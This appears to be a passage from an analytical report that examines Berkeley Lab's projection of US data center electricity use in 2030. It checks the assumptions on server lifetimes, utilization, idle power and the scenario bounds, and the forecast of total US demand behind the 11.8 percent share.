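Accounting periods are another indicator, since a company is supposed to spread a server's cost over the years it expects to use it. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) finds that the large cloud companies have lengthened these periods from three or four years to five or six. In early 2025 Amazon cut the period for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised it to five and a half for most of its servers.

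The investor Michael Burry argues that these periods are too long and that the industry will understate its costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 as a result. Cooper isn't persuaded, because companies that retire equipment early have to report the loss, as Amazon did with a charge of about $920 million. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, accepts that old chips still work but says this doesn't prove the accounting right. That is a fair point about profits, but it matters less for electricity, because an old chip draws power as long as its owner leaves it on, whatever its book value.

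The evidence supports an average accelerator lifetime of five years or a little more, and gives little support to three. Smith and colleagues test four years in the Low Accelerator Lifetime scenario. They go up to 5.5 only at the high end of their outer range, which seems cautious given that several large companies plan on six. One engineer they consulted said that servers used for training may later move to secondary clusters, which would lengthen their useful life.

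### Why a shorter life lowers electricity use

Shorter chip lives reduce projected electricity use because the model keeps each year's purchases the same however long servers last. If each server retires a year earlier, fewer are running at any time. Companies would presumably replace the retired chips, but the model doesn't include those extra purchases.

Smith and colleagues defend this by saying that the scenario covers uncertainty about how long servers already last, and that buyers have taken their own expectations into account. The argument works if buyers know the true lifespan and only the researchers don't, or if chip supply is too tight for anyone to buy replacements. But the scenario doesn't show that a wave of early failures would cut electricity use by 9 percent, because companies would try to restore the lost capacity and the new chips would draw power too.

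Shortening the assumed server lifetime from five years to four removes about 16 percent of the servers running in 2030. The share is less than a fifth because the servers that drop out are those bought in 2026, the smallest of the five annual batches.

The effect on electricity is smaller still, mainly because conventional servers, storage and networking don't change. A 16 percent cut in the AI servers' 357 TWh would be about 57 TWh, or 76 TWh with a PUE of 1.33, which is nearly 12 percent of the total. The published reduction is 59 TWh, or 9.1 percent. The rest of the gap is probably because servers bought in 2026 draw less power than later ones, though rounding in the server counts could also explain some of it.

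A longer life would have a smaller effect. A six-year life would add the servers bought in 2025, probably a little over 2 million. Epoch AI doesn't model retirements, reasoning that recent purchases make up most of the stock when sales are growing quickly. That is reasonable now, but in IDC's forecast, growth slows so much after 2026 that the age of retirement matters a good deal by 2030.

### Evidence from 2026

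Figures published in 2026 are well above the late-2025 data for spending and ASICs, and roughly level with it for the number of servers. In July, IDC raised its forecast for growth in AI infrastructure spending in 2026 from about 53 percent to 56 percent. TrendForce had expected worldwide AI server shipments to grow by about 28 percent in 2026 (I-Connect007, *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026*), but by August it expected 31 percent (Evertiq, *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026).

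Electricity use doesn't necessarily rise in step with spending on servers. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives IDC figures showing that revenue from GPU servers rose 28 percent in a year, while the number sold fell 10.8 percent and the average price rose from about $118,600 to $170,200. Some of the price increase reflects more powerful machines, but vendors attribute it mainly to component shortages and the price of memory, which don't make a server use more electricity.

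Two forecasts of AI server shipments in 2027 can be roughly compared with Berkeley Lab's projection. Lee (2026), in *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion*, reports that MIC, a Taiwanese institute, expects shipments of 5.4 million worldwide. DIGITIMES (2026), in *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA*, forecasts 4.65 million. If three quarters of these servers go to the United States, in line with its share of spending, it will receive 3.5 to 4.1 million. Berkeley Lab's figures imply an average of about 3.9 million a year from 2027 to 2029, presumably with a little less in 2027. The match is good, although the forecasters may not define an AI server in the same way.

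The mix of chips is changing more than IDC expected in 2025. It forecast that the ASIC share would rise until 2026 and then return to its 2024 level by 2030. DIGITIMES expects Google's TPU servers alone to exceed 40 percent of AI servers in 2027, ahead of Nvidia's. Even with only four chips per server, that would be more than 7 million TPUs, compared with about 5.9 million ASICs of all kinds in 2030 in the High ASIC scenario. Revenue from servers with ASICs and similar chips rose 238 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC's sales data. The High ASIC scenario now appears to include too few ASICs. The effect on total electricity use may still be small, because many of these servers would replace GPU servers.

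Power shortages are the main evidence that the projection is too high. Stolarski and colleagues write that power, cooling and unfinished buildings increasingly limit how fast companies can start using AI servers. DIGITIMES describes a large backlog of AI data center projects in North America that are waiting for electricity. The model doesn't account for these delays, so it probably overstates electricity use in 2026 and 2027. But servers that are only waiting for a grid connection could still be running by 2030.

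## How much power does an AI server draw over a year?

In the 2030 Reference Case, the average AI server draws a little over a third of its rated power. That fraction depends on assumptions about how busy servers are and how much power they draw when idle. In Smith and colleagues' tests, raising two of these assumed values changed the projection more than any change to shipments or lifetimes did.

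### Rated, operational and idle power

A server's rated power is the sum of the maximum power of all its components. Engineers use it to size cables and power supplies, so it has to cover the unlikely case where every component peaks at once. Servers draw less than this during typical work (operational power), and less still when idle (idle power).

Shehabi and colleagues set the operational power of AI servers at 70 percent of rated power and their idle power at 20 percent, and the Reference Case keeps both values. It also assumes 80 percent utilization for servers that train AI models and, by 2030, 20 percent for servers that do inference. The averages are then:

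*training server = (0.80 × 70%) + (0.20 × 20%) = 60% of rated power*

*inference server = (0.20 × 70%) + (0.80 × 20%) = 30% of rated power*

An eight-GPU server rated at 10.2 kilowatts would average 6.1 kilowatts when used for training and 3.1 kilowatts when used for inference. The inference server would use more than half its electricity while idle.

Smith and colleagues average the two utilization rates, weighting them by the shares of AI server power used for training and inference. Using information from Omdia, they put training's share at about 35 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2030. Mean utilization in 2030 is therefore 32 percent, and average power is 36 percent of rated power. With the 2024 split and all other assumptions unchanged, average power would be 40.5 percent of rated power, so the shift toward inference lowers the projection.

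### Racks of four-GPU servers

The rated power of AI servers has risen quickly with each generation of chips. Shehabi and colleagues list 6.5 kilowatts for an eight-GPU server with Nvidia's A100 chips, 10.2 with the H100 and 12.2 with the B100.

The newest chips are moving into four-GPU servers, in racks such as the NVL72. Smith and colleagues assume that 55 percent of advanced GPUs go into four-GPU servers in 2024, 75 percent in 2026 and all of them by 2030. In the Reference Case, eight-GPU servers average just over 4 kilowatts from 2026, while four-GPU servers peak at just over 2 kilowatts, so both draw about 500 watts per GPU. The move to smaller servers therefore lowers the average power per server but doesn't save electricity, because the same number of chips needs twice as many servers.

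The rated power of new four-GPU servers rises until 2026 and then stays roughly flat, because the forecast counts later chips as B300-equivalents. The average across all servers in use takes longer to level off because older machines remain in service. The average for servers with ASICs follows a similar path, rising from 950 watts in 2024 to more than 2 kilowatts in 2030.

### Measurements of servers in training

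The assumption about operational power has the best evidence. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a server with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Their readings came from the rack's power supply, so they include the server's memory, fans and ordinary processors. The server was rated at 10.2 kilowatts.

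| Activity | GPU utilization | Median power (kW) | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | – | 1.86 | 18% |
| Training an image classifier, 512 images at a time | 36% | 4.68 | 46% |
| Training an image classifier, 4,096 images at a time | 77% | 6.26 | 61% |
| Training a language model (Llama 2, 13 billion parameters) | 93% | 7.92 | 78% |
| Stress test of GPUs and processors | 100% | 8.43 | 83% |

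Even a stress test that pushed the GPUs and processors to their limits used only 83 percent of rated power. A straight line between idle and full power seems to approximate power use during training fairly well. It gives 4.2, 6.9 and 8.0 kilowatts for the three training runs, all within 11 percent of the measurements.

The image classifier drew less power with small batches, but training took almost 27 hours instead of about five and used four times as much electricity.

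One server is a small sample. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) combined the Brookhaven data with public benchmark results from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company that ran training jobs on up to 64 servers at once. Across nine workloads, average power ranged from 4.6 to 7.79 kilowatts per server, or 45 to 76 percent of rated power. They fitted a curve in which power rises with the amount of computation, then levels off. For a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s training a large model, the curve predicts 7.3 kilowatts per server, or 72 percent of rated power.

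The 70 percent figure therefore looks sound for H100 servers in training. Shehabi and colleagues had access to an early version of this analysis, which found an average of 74 percent, and chose a slightly lower figure because some commercial work wouldn't use the hardware fully. But Newkirk and colleagues caution that the largest commercial training runs, which use tens of thousands of GPUs, may behave differently. Most servers running in 2030 will also have newer chips than the H100.

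The training estimate may also be a little low because it counts some pauses twice. Smith and colleagues define training utilization to include the pauses when chips wait for data from one another, but the measured averages already include them. Training is only 20 percent of AI power in 2030, so this can't change the total much.

### Measurements of servers doing inference

In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) ran the language model Llama 3 70B on a server with four H100 GPUs at the National Laboratory of the Rockies and sent it requests at different rates. The combined power draw of the GPUs and processors leveled off at about 2.8 kilowatts, 80 percent of their rated 3.52 kilowatts.

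They reached that level at only 25 requests a second, although the server could produce more text per second at higher rates. This is a problem for Berkeley Lab's formula, which assumes that power rises linearly with computational load. The formula works well if servers alternate between heavy load and idling. But if operators spread light traffic over many servers, each could draw nearly full operational power while using only part of its computing capacity.

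*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight GPUs handled requests based on traffic to a Microsoft coding service. Concentrating the work on fewer GPUs cut energy use by 44 percent, though average utilization barely changed. But 95th-percentile response time rose by at least 80 percent, which few commercial services would accept. Operators who put speed first will tend to spread the work out, so the formula probably gives too low an estimate for inference.

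Metered data from whole AI facilities would answer much of this question, but large cloud companies rarely disclose it. Vercellino and colleagues instead used their server measurements to simulate a year in a 1-megawatt inference facility and a 10-megawatt training facility, excluding cooling. The table compares their results with those from Berkeley Lab's formula, showing average power as a percentage of rated power.

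| Utilization | Berkeley Lab's formula | Simulated inference facility | Simulated training facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 26% | 24% |
| 40% | 40% | 39% | 36% |
| 60% | 50% | 53% | 47% |
| 80% | 60% | 66% | 59% |

The numbers are close, but the simulation is only a partial check. It defines utilization as the share of servers in use, so it does not deal with lightly loaded machines. Its idle power of 420 watts per server, 12 percent of the rated power, covers only GPUs and processors, not memory or fans.

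The best measurement of a large group of chips in everyday use comes from a university, where Lei and colleagues monitored 756 GPUs for 31 days in early 2026. The chips used 41.6 percent of the energy they would have used at constant rated power, compared with the 36 percent that Berkeley Lab's assumptions imply for whole servers in 2030. University researchers use GPUs differently from a commercial chatbot's customers, though, so the result supports the general level of Berkeley Lab's figure more than its exact value.

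### How much power does an idle AI server draw?

The 20 percent assumption is based on the single Brookhaven server, which used 18 percent of its rated power when idle. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power could reach 50 percent of rated power in commercial AI data centers, especially those where users need quick responses. Operators there may change the power settings to keep servers more active. A hardware architect at a large chip manufacturer confirmed the 20 percent figure, but did not confirm whether it holds once customers install and manage the servers themselves.

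The figures for commercial idle power and inference utilization are based on expert opinion, not measurement, and some of that opinion is second-hand. For example, John Shalf of Berkeley Lab passed on what contacts at cloud companies had said.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that 20 percent is slightly low for inference. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, found that an idle H100 draws 72 watts when empty and 122 watts with a program loaded. In records from 14 H100s in commercial use, these figures averaged 75 and 146 watts. The amount of data in memory made no measurable difference. Loading any program causes the chip to raise its clock speed to the maximum and keep it there, even when idle. Lei and colleagues left a GPU in this state for 34 minutes, and its power never fell back.

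Inference servers spend much of their time idle with a model loaded, because reloading it would keep users waiting. If the Brookhaven server was idle with no program loaded, adding the extra 50 to 71 watts for each of its eight GPUs would raise its idle power to 22 to 24 percent of rated power. Some other chips draw a larger share. In Vadari's results, a loaded but idle A100 drew 27 percent of the rated power of the chip alone, and an L40S, a smaller data center GPU, drew 29 percent.

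So the High Inference Energy scenario's value of 30 percent seems reasonable as a high estimate. An average idle power of 50 percent is harder to explain, because the loaded H100s drew only 17 to 21 percent of their rated power even at full clock speed. The experts may have been thinking of servers that receive few requests, which aren't idle by the model's definition but can draw a lot of power for the little work they do.

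If idle power were 50 percent and utilization stayed the same, the average AI server would draw 56 percent of its rated power. US data centers would then use at least 880 TWh in 2030, which is above the top of Berkeley Lab's outer range.

### Why Berkeley Lab halved inference utilization

The 2024 Report assumed 40 percent utilization for inference. Smith and colleagues lowered this to 20 percent by 2030 after several experts told them it was much too high. Most inference requests come directly from people, so companies need enough servers for peak hours, and many of those servers are lightly used the rest of the time. The experts thought utilization was probably similar to that of conventional servers in companies' own data centers, and the new values are based on those servers. If inference utilization were still 40 percent, the average AI server in 2030 would draw 44 percent of its rated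 power instead of 36 percent, an increase of 22 percent.

The explanation is convincing, but daily peaks alone don't seem to justify average utilization as low as 20 percent. Vercellino and colleagues modeled demand in their inference simulation on Microsoft Azure traffic, in which requests climb after 9 a.m., fall after 10 p.m. and are lower at weekends. At 20 percent average utilization, half the simulated facility's servers were idle even at the yearly peak. At 40 percent, the facility was full at the busiest times but still answered every request. At 60 percent it failed to answer about 3 percent of requests, and at 80 percent about 15 percent.

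Companies have other reasons to keep spare capacity, such as equipment failures, expected growth and models that few people use. The 14 commercial GPUs in Vadari's records averaged only 0.11 percent utilization over 18 days, but that group is too small to represent the industry.

Measurements from Google, however, suggest that AI servers are busier than Berkeley Lab assumes. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports data from the servers that run the company's Gemini assistant. Google also keeps machines in reserve for traffic spikes and failures, yet idle machines accounted for only 10 percent of the energy attributed to a median text prompt in May 2025. Under Berkeley Lab's assumptions for inference, idle time would account for more than half of a server's energy. With the operational and idle power that Berkeley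 Lab assumes, servers would have to be working about 70 percent of the time to match Google's figure.

This comparison probably overstates Google's utilization as Berkeley Lab defines it. A machine that Google counts as active may be working well below its capacity. The 10 percent also describes the model that answered the median prompt, and less popular models with poorly used servers can need much more energy per prompt. Google is also better able than most companies to keep machines busy, because it moves models between them as demand changes. It says improved utilization alone cut energy per prompt by a factor of 1.4 in a year.

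At the university, GPUs serving live requests were active for 39 percent of the time they had a program loaded. Lei and colleagues also replayed traffic patterns from services run by OpenAI, Microsoft and the Chinese model developer Qwen, and the GPUs were active between 24 and 86 percent of the time. Active time is again an upper limit on computational utilization, but 20 percent still looks closer to the bottom of the plausible range than to the middle, at least for the large operators that buy most AI servers.

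### The High Inference Energy scenario

To allow for this uncertainty, Smith and colleagues raise inference utilization to 30 percent and the idle power of all AI servers to 30 percent of rated power. They keep training utilization at 80 percent.

| 2030 assumptions | Reference Case | High Inference Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utilization | (0.2 × 80%) + (0.8 × 20%) = 32% | (0.2 × 80%) + (0.8 × 30%) = 40% |
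| Power while working | 0.32 × 70% = 22.4% | 0.40 × 70% = 28% |
| Power while idle | 0.68 × 20% = 13.6% | 0.60 × 30% = 18% |
| Average power, share of rated power | 36% | 46% |

The average rises by 28 percent, which matches the published result. Setting operational power at 60, 75 or 80 percent of rated power would give the same increase, so the match supports the method but doesn't confirm the 70 percent figure.

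Raising idle power alone would increase the average by 19 percent, compared with 11 percent for raising utilization alone. AI servers use 357 TWh in the Reference Case, so a 28 percent increase adds about 100 TWh. The scenario's total is 133 TWh higher, at 782 TWh. Cooling and power distribution must account for the other 33 TWh, which again implies a PUE of about 1.33 for AI servers. The number of servers doesn't change, so the scenario needs no extra grid capacity in Berkeley Lab's calculation.

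The derivation also suggests that the weighting may be wrong. Smith and colleagues describe the 20 percent for training as a share of the power that AI servers draw. But a training server draws twice as large a fraction of its rated power as an inference server, so training could account for 20 percent of the electricity with only 11 percent of the capacity. Weighted by capacity, average power in the Reference Case would be 33 percent of rated power instead of 36, and AI servers would use about 26 TWh less. The increase in the High Inference Energy scenario would then be 33 percent. The published figure is 28 percent, which suggests that the researchers treated the 20 percent as a share of capacity. That is correct only if Omdia's shares refer to capacity.

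### Would AI agents raise utilization?

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could work at night, when fewer people use chatbots. That would fill some of the idle hours behind the 20 percent figure, but there is little direct evidence of this so far. Vercellino and colleagues mention agents only in passing, as a reason computing loads are becoming more variable and harder to model.

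The closest measurements are of batch inference, in which a model processes a fixed set of inputs while nobody waits for each answer. In Lei and colleagues' university data, GPUs doing this work were inactive for 12 percent of the time they had a program loaded, compared with 61 percent for live requests. Agents whose tasks can wait until morning might keep servers similarly busy. Agents with users waiting for results would instead add to the daytime peak, and companies would need more servers to cover it.

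In Berkeley Lab's model, each 10-percentage-point increase in inference utilization would add roughly 50 TWh of electricity use in 2030, including cooling. The model keeps server purchases fixed, so it counts all of the extra utilization as extra work. If companies instead bought fewer servers and used them more fully, the same computing would take less electricity because fewer machines would be drawing power while idle.

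## Why does the estimate range from 9.5 to 15.3 percent?

Smith and colleagues calculated the total for 2030 seven times, changing only the assumptions about AI servers. They used a Reference Case, four sensitivity scenarios that each test one uncertainty in the data, and two outer bounds that combine the changes.

| Scenario | Change from the Reference Case | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Difference | Share of US electricity |
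|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | – | 649 | – | 11.8% |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and ASICs | 578 | −10.8% | 10.5% |
| High ASIC | 15% more ASICs | 664 | +2.4% | 12.1% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | −9.1% | 10.7% |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power and inference utilization of 30% instead of 20% | 782 | +20.6% | 14.2% |
| Compounded Uncertainty, low | Every value at its lowest | 521 | −19.6% | 9.5% |
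| Compounded Uncertainty, high | Every value at its highest | 843 | +29.9% | 15.3% |

All seven shares use the same forecast of total US consumption, so they rise and fall in step with the terawatt-hours.

### Which assumptions matter most?

High Inference Energy changes the total by 133 TWh, slightly more than Consolidated Deployment (71 TWh) and Low Accelerator Lifetime (59 TWh) combined. High ASIC adds only 15 TWh.

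Two of these scenarios change two assumptions at once, so the individual assumptions rank slightly differently. A 15 percent cut in accelerators removes 71 TWh, which means AI servers and their cooling use about 475 TWh in the Reference Case. The rest of the table below follows from that figure and the model's power formula, except the effect of a 5.5-year lifetime, which is a rough estimate from the upper bound.

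| Assumption | Change tested | Approximate effect in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle power of AI servers | 20% to 30% of rated power | +90 |
| Accelerator lifetime | 5 years to 4, or to 5.5 | −59, or +27 |
| GPU shipments | 15% fewer | −56 |
| Inference utilization | 20% to 30% | +53 |
| ASIC shipments | 15% fewer or more | −15 or +15 |
| Training utilization | 80% to 75%, or to 85% | −7 or +7 |

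The effects of idle power and inference utilization add up to more than 133 TWh because a busier server spends less time idle.

Idle power changes the estimate most, mainly because Smith and colleagues raised it by 50 percent but changed shipments by only 15 percent. If each assumption changed by 10 percent, the total would move by about 47 TWh for shipments of all accelerators, a little under 30 for lifetime, 18 for idle power and 11 for inference utilization. The total is therefore more sensitive to the shipment forecast than to idle power. Because that forecast has been unstable, a larger change to shipments would have been easy to justify.

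### How the bounds add up

For the upper bound, which is 194 TWh above the Reference Case, Smith and colleagues use the high values from High ASIC and High Inference Energy. Those values add 148 TWh on their own. They also raise accelerator lifetime to 5.5 years and training utilization to 85 percent, because they have little reliable data on either. No sensitivity scenario includes these two values.

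The other 46 TWh has three sources. About 4 TWh comes from the extra ASIC servers also drawing 28 percent more power each. Higher training utilization adds 5 or 6 TWh. The remaining 36 TWh or so must come from the longer lifetime, which keeps another half-year's purchases of servers running. Those older servers would add only about 27 TWh at Reference Case power levels, but they too draw more power in the upper bound.

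Multiplication has the opposite effect on the lower bound. Consolidated Deployment and Low Accelerator Lifetime remove 130 TWh between them, and cutting training utilization to 75 percent removes about 5 more. These cuts add up to about 135 TWh, but the lower bound is only 128 TWh below the Reference Case. The cuts overlap because companies that buy 15 percent fewer servers have fewer to retire a year early.

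The choice of values also makes the range lopsided. Smith and colleagues never set GPU shipments above IDC's forecast, and they never set idle power or inference utilization below the Reference Case. The lower bound therefore comes almost entirely from assuming fewer servers, and the upper bound mostly from assuming that each server uses more electricity.

If idle power and inference utilization were left at 20 percent, the upper bound would be only about 700 TWh, or 12.7 percent of US electricity. The rest of the upper bound depends on those two quantities, which are poorly measured. The upper bound would be about 920 TWh if it included 15 percent more GPUs as well as 15 percent more ASICs.

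### Why "up to 15 percent" is misleading

Smith and colleagues call the range a "stress test" and attach no probability to it, so it can't be read as a confidence interval. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* that the spread between organizations' forecasts for 2030 reflects differing assumptions and has no statistical meaning.

The upper bound requires five of the assumptions to be high at once, so its likelihood depends on whether they are linked. If each had a one-in-five chance of being at least that high, independently of the others, the chance of all five would be 1 in 3,125. These odds are invented, and the assumptions are probably not independent. Strong demand for AI could lead companies to buy more ASICs, keep old chips running and use their servers more heavily at the same time. Smith and colleagues don't assume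 such a link, but it would make the upper bound much more likely.

"About 12 percent if current trends continue" summarizes the findings much better than "up to 15 percent," which reports only the highest of seven results and leaves out the central estimate of 11.8 percent. The highest result is 194 TWh above the central estimate, a difference slightly larger than the total electricity US data centers used in 2024.

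The wording of the June 2026 report is partly to blame. Its executive summary says that data centers "could be between" 9.5 and 15.3 percent, and the report explains only later that the assumptions are unlikely to reach their extremes together. Marshall gave the central figure prominently but didn't explain how the researchers had built the range he presented.

### What the range leaves out

For all seven results, Smith and colleagues assume that current trends and practices continue, and they name several things that could make this assumption wrong. They also hold PUE and operational power fixed, although the 2024 Report varied both.

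| Omitted factor | Likely direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technological breakthroughs | Either | Computing could need less energy, but people could use much more of it |
| Market shifts | Either | Investors could withdraw, or demand could exceed the late-2025 forecasts |
| Supply chains | Mostly down | Shortages limit purchases, though new factories could later raise them |
| Regulation | Mostly down | States could restrict construction, though faster permits would help it |
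| Grid power availability | Down | The model already assumes power for every server |
| PUE | Either | A 10% change moves the total by 65 TWh |
| Operational power | Either | A change from 70% to 60% or 80% of rated power moves the total by about 42 TWh |

It is hard to predict whether changes in technology will raise or lower electricity use, because efficiency affects demand. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body separate from the US agency EIA, reports that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* adds that newer uses, such as video generation and AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text requests.

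*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) tests the effect of efficiency in an energy-economy model. In its baseline, AI data centers use about 420 TWh in 2030. US demand is lower than the baseline in both scenarios where efficiency improves, and the researchers call the scenario with faster improvement implausible because its demand is so low. Xie and colleagues conclude that efficiency breakthroughs often widen the range of possible outcomes, because they cut the energy needed for each task but also speed up adoption.

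**Markets.** A lack of financing could limit growth. IEA (2026) estimates in *Key questions on energy and AI* that data centers worldwide need $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030, more than AI companies can fund themselves. Growth therefore depends partly on lenders and shareholders, who had become more cautious by early 2026. Forecasters have meanwhile raised their projections. BloombergNEF raised its projection in December and again, steeply, in July 2026, and James reports that its projection for 2035 grew about 2.5-fold in 15 months.

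A downturn would reduce electricity use only gradually, because servers already bought would keep running. If companies halved their purchases of AI servers from 2029 on, the Reference Case would fall to roughly 540 TWh, still above the lower bound. If they halved them from 2028 on, it would fall to about 490 TWh, below the bound.

The most pressing supply-chain shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which IEA expects to last until at least late 2027. Analysts it cites think current memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide. In the Reference Case, US AI servers draw an average of 41 GW in 2030, or 36 percent of their rated power. This implies that US data centers buy servers with a total rated power of about 113 GW over five years, or an average of 23 GW a year. Purchases in 2026 and 2027 are below 23 GW a year, but if IEA's figure also refers to rated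 power, those purchases would still take most of the world's supply.

The shortage therefore leaves little room for purchases to exceed the projection before 2028. It may not lower the projection much, because IDC's analysts use memory production data and should already have allowed for some of the shortage. A new chip factory takes about two years to start operating, so the shortage could ease considerably by 2030.

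At least nine states have considered repealing tax incentives for data centers, and New York is considering a one-year moratorium on large ones, according to energy consultant Stephen Bessasparis in *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Such measures could move construction to other states and leave the national total almost unchanged. Local opposition is more widespread. According to the IEA, 20 US projects worth an estimated $98 billion were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

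Power shortages can only lower the total. IEA reports waits of five to ten years for grid connections in many places and about five years for gas turbines. If one AI server in ten still lacked power in 2030, data centers would use about 47 TWh less. Some developers plan to avoid the wait by generating electricity on site. IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation could serve data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only about a fifth of the US projects had begun clearing land or building.

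Smith and colleagues hold both PUE and operational power fixed because they trust their data. This is a good reason to keep the central values but a weak reason to give them no range, especially since the operational power measurements come mainly from H100 servers doing training. Varying PUE by 10 percent would widen the outer bounds to about 469 and 927 TWh, or roughly 8.5 to 17 percent of US electricity.

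### Is it reasonable to leave them out?

Smith and colleagues' argument that any estimate of the outside changes would be speculative has some merit. Each sensitivity scenario addresses a specific doubt that came from a dataset or an industry expert, so readers can trace the result to its cause and disagree with it. A scenario for an AI crash would have no comparable source. Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, urges regulators to examine the assumptions behind forecasts, and tying each scenario to a source makes that easier.

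But leaving a factor out also requires a guess that its effect is zero. For grid power, this guess is hard to defend given the long waits that IEA reports. It also pushes the projection upward, the direction in which Koomey says analysts have tended to err about information technology for decades. The existing range already relies on judgment, since no dataset provides the high accelerator lifetime of 5.5 years or the 15 percent by which shipments might be too high.

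Scenarios can be useful even without probabilities. IEA's model also starts from server shipments, but IEA publishes three alternatives to its central case. Lift-Off assumes stronger adoption of AI and fewer bottlenecks. Headwinds assumes weaker demand, less investment and delays in getting power. High Efficiency assumes the same demand for AI with less energy per task. Berkeley Lab could have done something similar, even if it only showed how its estimate would change if a tenth of the servers had no power.

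The omission matters most to readers who want a forecast. The range is wide if only the model's input values are uncertain, because it pushes them all in one direction, but it is probably too narrow to capture the uncertainty in how much electricity data centers will actually use. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) reports that nine recent projections collected by EPRI run from 235 to more than 1,000 TWh in 2030.

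Bessasparis gives an example of what can happen when planners rely on a trend. Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7 percent a year for two decades, and forecasters expected this to continue. The Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear plants, but the energy shocks of the 1970s broke the trend. The Supply System finished only one plant, and in 1983 it announced it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds.

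He recommends that planners compare many possible futures and look for investments that make sense in most of them. Berkeley Lab's seven results are too narrow for this, because none includes a market crash, a power shortage or a breakthrough in efficiency. A utility deciding whether to build a power plant would have to add those cases itself.

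## What do the percentage and the gigawatt figures depend on?

Berkeley Lab's equipment model produces only the 649 TWh figure. Smith and colleagues also needed a forecast of all US electricity use to get the 11.8 percent figure. To get gigawatts of grid capacity, they needed an assumption about how fully data centers use their grid connections.

### The forecast behind the 11.8 percent

Smith and colleagues calculate that the US total of about 5,500 TWh, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), implies that electricity use outside data centers will grow by 926 TWh from 2024 to 2030. That is 24 percent, or about 3.6 percent a year.

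Such growth would be a sharp change. EIA estimates that total US demand, including data centers, grew by about 0.1 percent a year from 2005 to 2019 and 1.7 percent a year from 2020 to 2025. Retail electricity sales rose by about 83 TWh between 2024 and 2025. In Berkeley Lab's model, data center use grew by about 42 TWh that year, so all other use grew by roughly 1 percent.

NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) combines demand forecasts that utilities and grid planners submitted in mid-2025. The forecasts cover the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. Planners include a data center once its developer has made enough commitments to require grid studies. NERC notes that the grid operators for Texas and for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest have since revised their forecasts. Some large projects there have slowed or fallen through, while requests for later years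 keep growing.

A separate tally of utility forecasts gives nearly the same total. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) added up the forecasts filed with the federal energy regulator and found that US electricity use would rise 32 percent by 2030. Applied to 2025 use of about 4,200 TWh, that increase gives about 5,540 TWh. So 5,500 TWh fairly summarizes what utilities expect, but the agreement doesn't show that those forecasts are right, because both totals rely on largely the same utilities.

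There are good reasons to think they expect too much. Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that many regulated utilities have an incentive to overstate growth, because it helps them justify investments that earn them a return. Congress has also ended or restricted tax credits for electric vehicles, heat pumps and hydrogen production. Environmental groups commissioned the review, but its hydrogen example is hard to dismiss. The Texas forecast includes 8 to 9 GW of new plants that make hydrogen with electricity, but the whole country had only 0.116 GW of such plants in 2024. If 8 GW of these plants ran constantly, they would use 70 TWh a year, about 8 percent of the 926 TWh.

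### What if other demand grows more slowly?

EIA's long-term outlook is much lower than the utilities' forecasts. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that EIA projects US electricity consumption will grow 0.9 to 1.6 percent a year to 2050. At 1.6 percent a year from 2025, the country would use about 4,550 TWh in 2030, and 649 TWh would be 14.3 percent of that.

But this calculation combines two inconsistent forecasts. OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026), which reprints EIA's text, gives 446 to 818 TWh for data center servers in 2050. In Berkeley Lab's Reference Case, servers use about 425 TWh in 2030, nearly as much as EIA's low figure for 2050. EIA's total therefore includes too little electricity for the data centers Berkeley Lab projects. EIA's growth rate is also an average over 25 years, so growth before 2030 could be faster.

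It is better to keep the 649 TWh and vary only the growth of other demand, which was about 3,900 TWh in 2024.

| Growth of other demand, 2024 to 2030 | Total US use in 2030 (TWh) | Data centers' share of use | Data centers' part of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% a year (implied by NERC's total) | about 5,500 | 11.8% | 33% |
| 1.7% a year | about 4,960 | 13.1% | 52% |
| 1% a year | about 4,790 | 13.6% | 66% |
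| None | about 4,550 | 14.3% | 100% |

The 1 percent row uses the same growth rate that *Powering Intelligence* (2024), an earlier EPRI report, used to estimate data centers' share of each state's electricity in 2030. Other customers' use also seems to have grown by close to 1 percent in 2025. At that rate, Berkeley Lab's outer range of 521 to 843 TWh would be about 11.2 to 16.9 percent of US electricity, instead of 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

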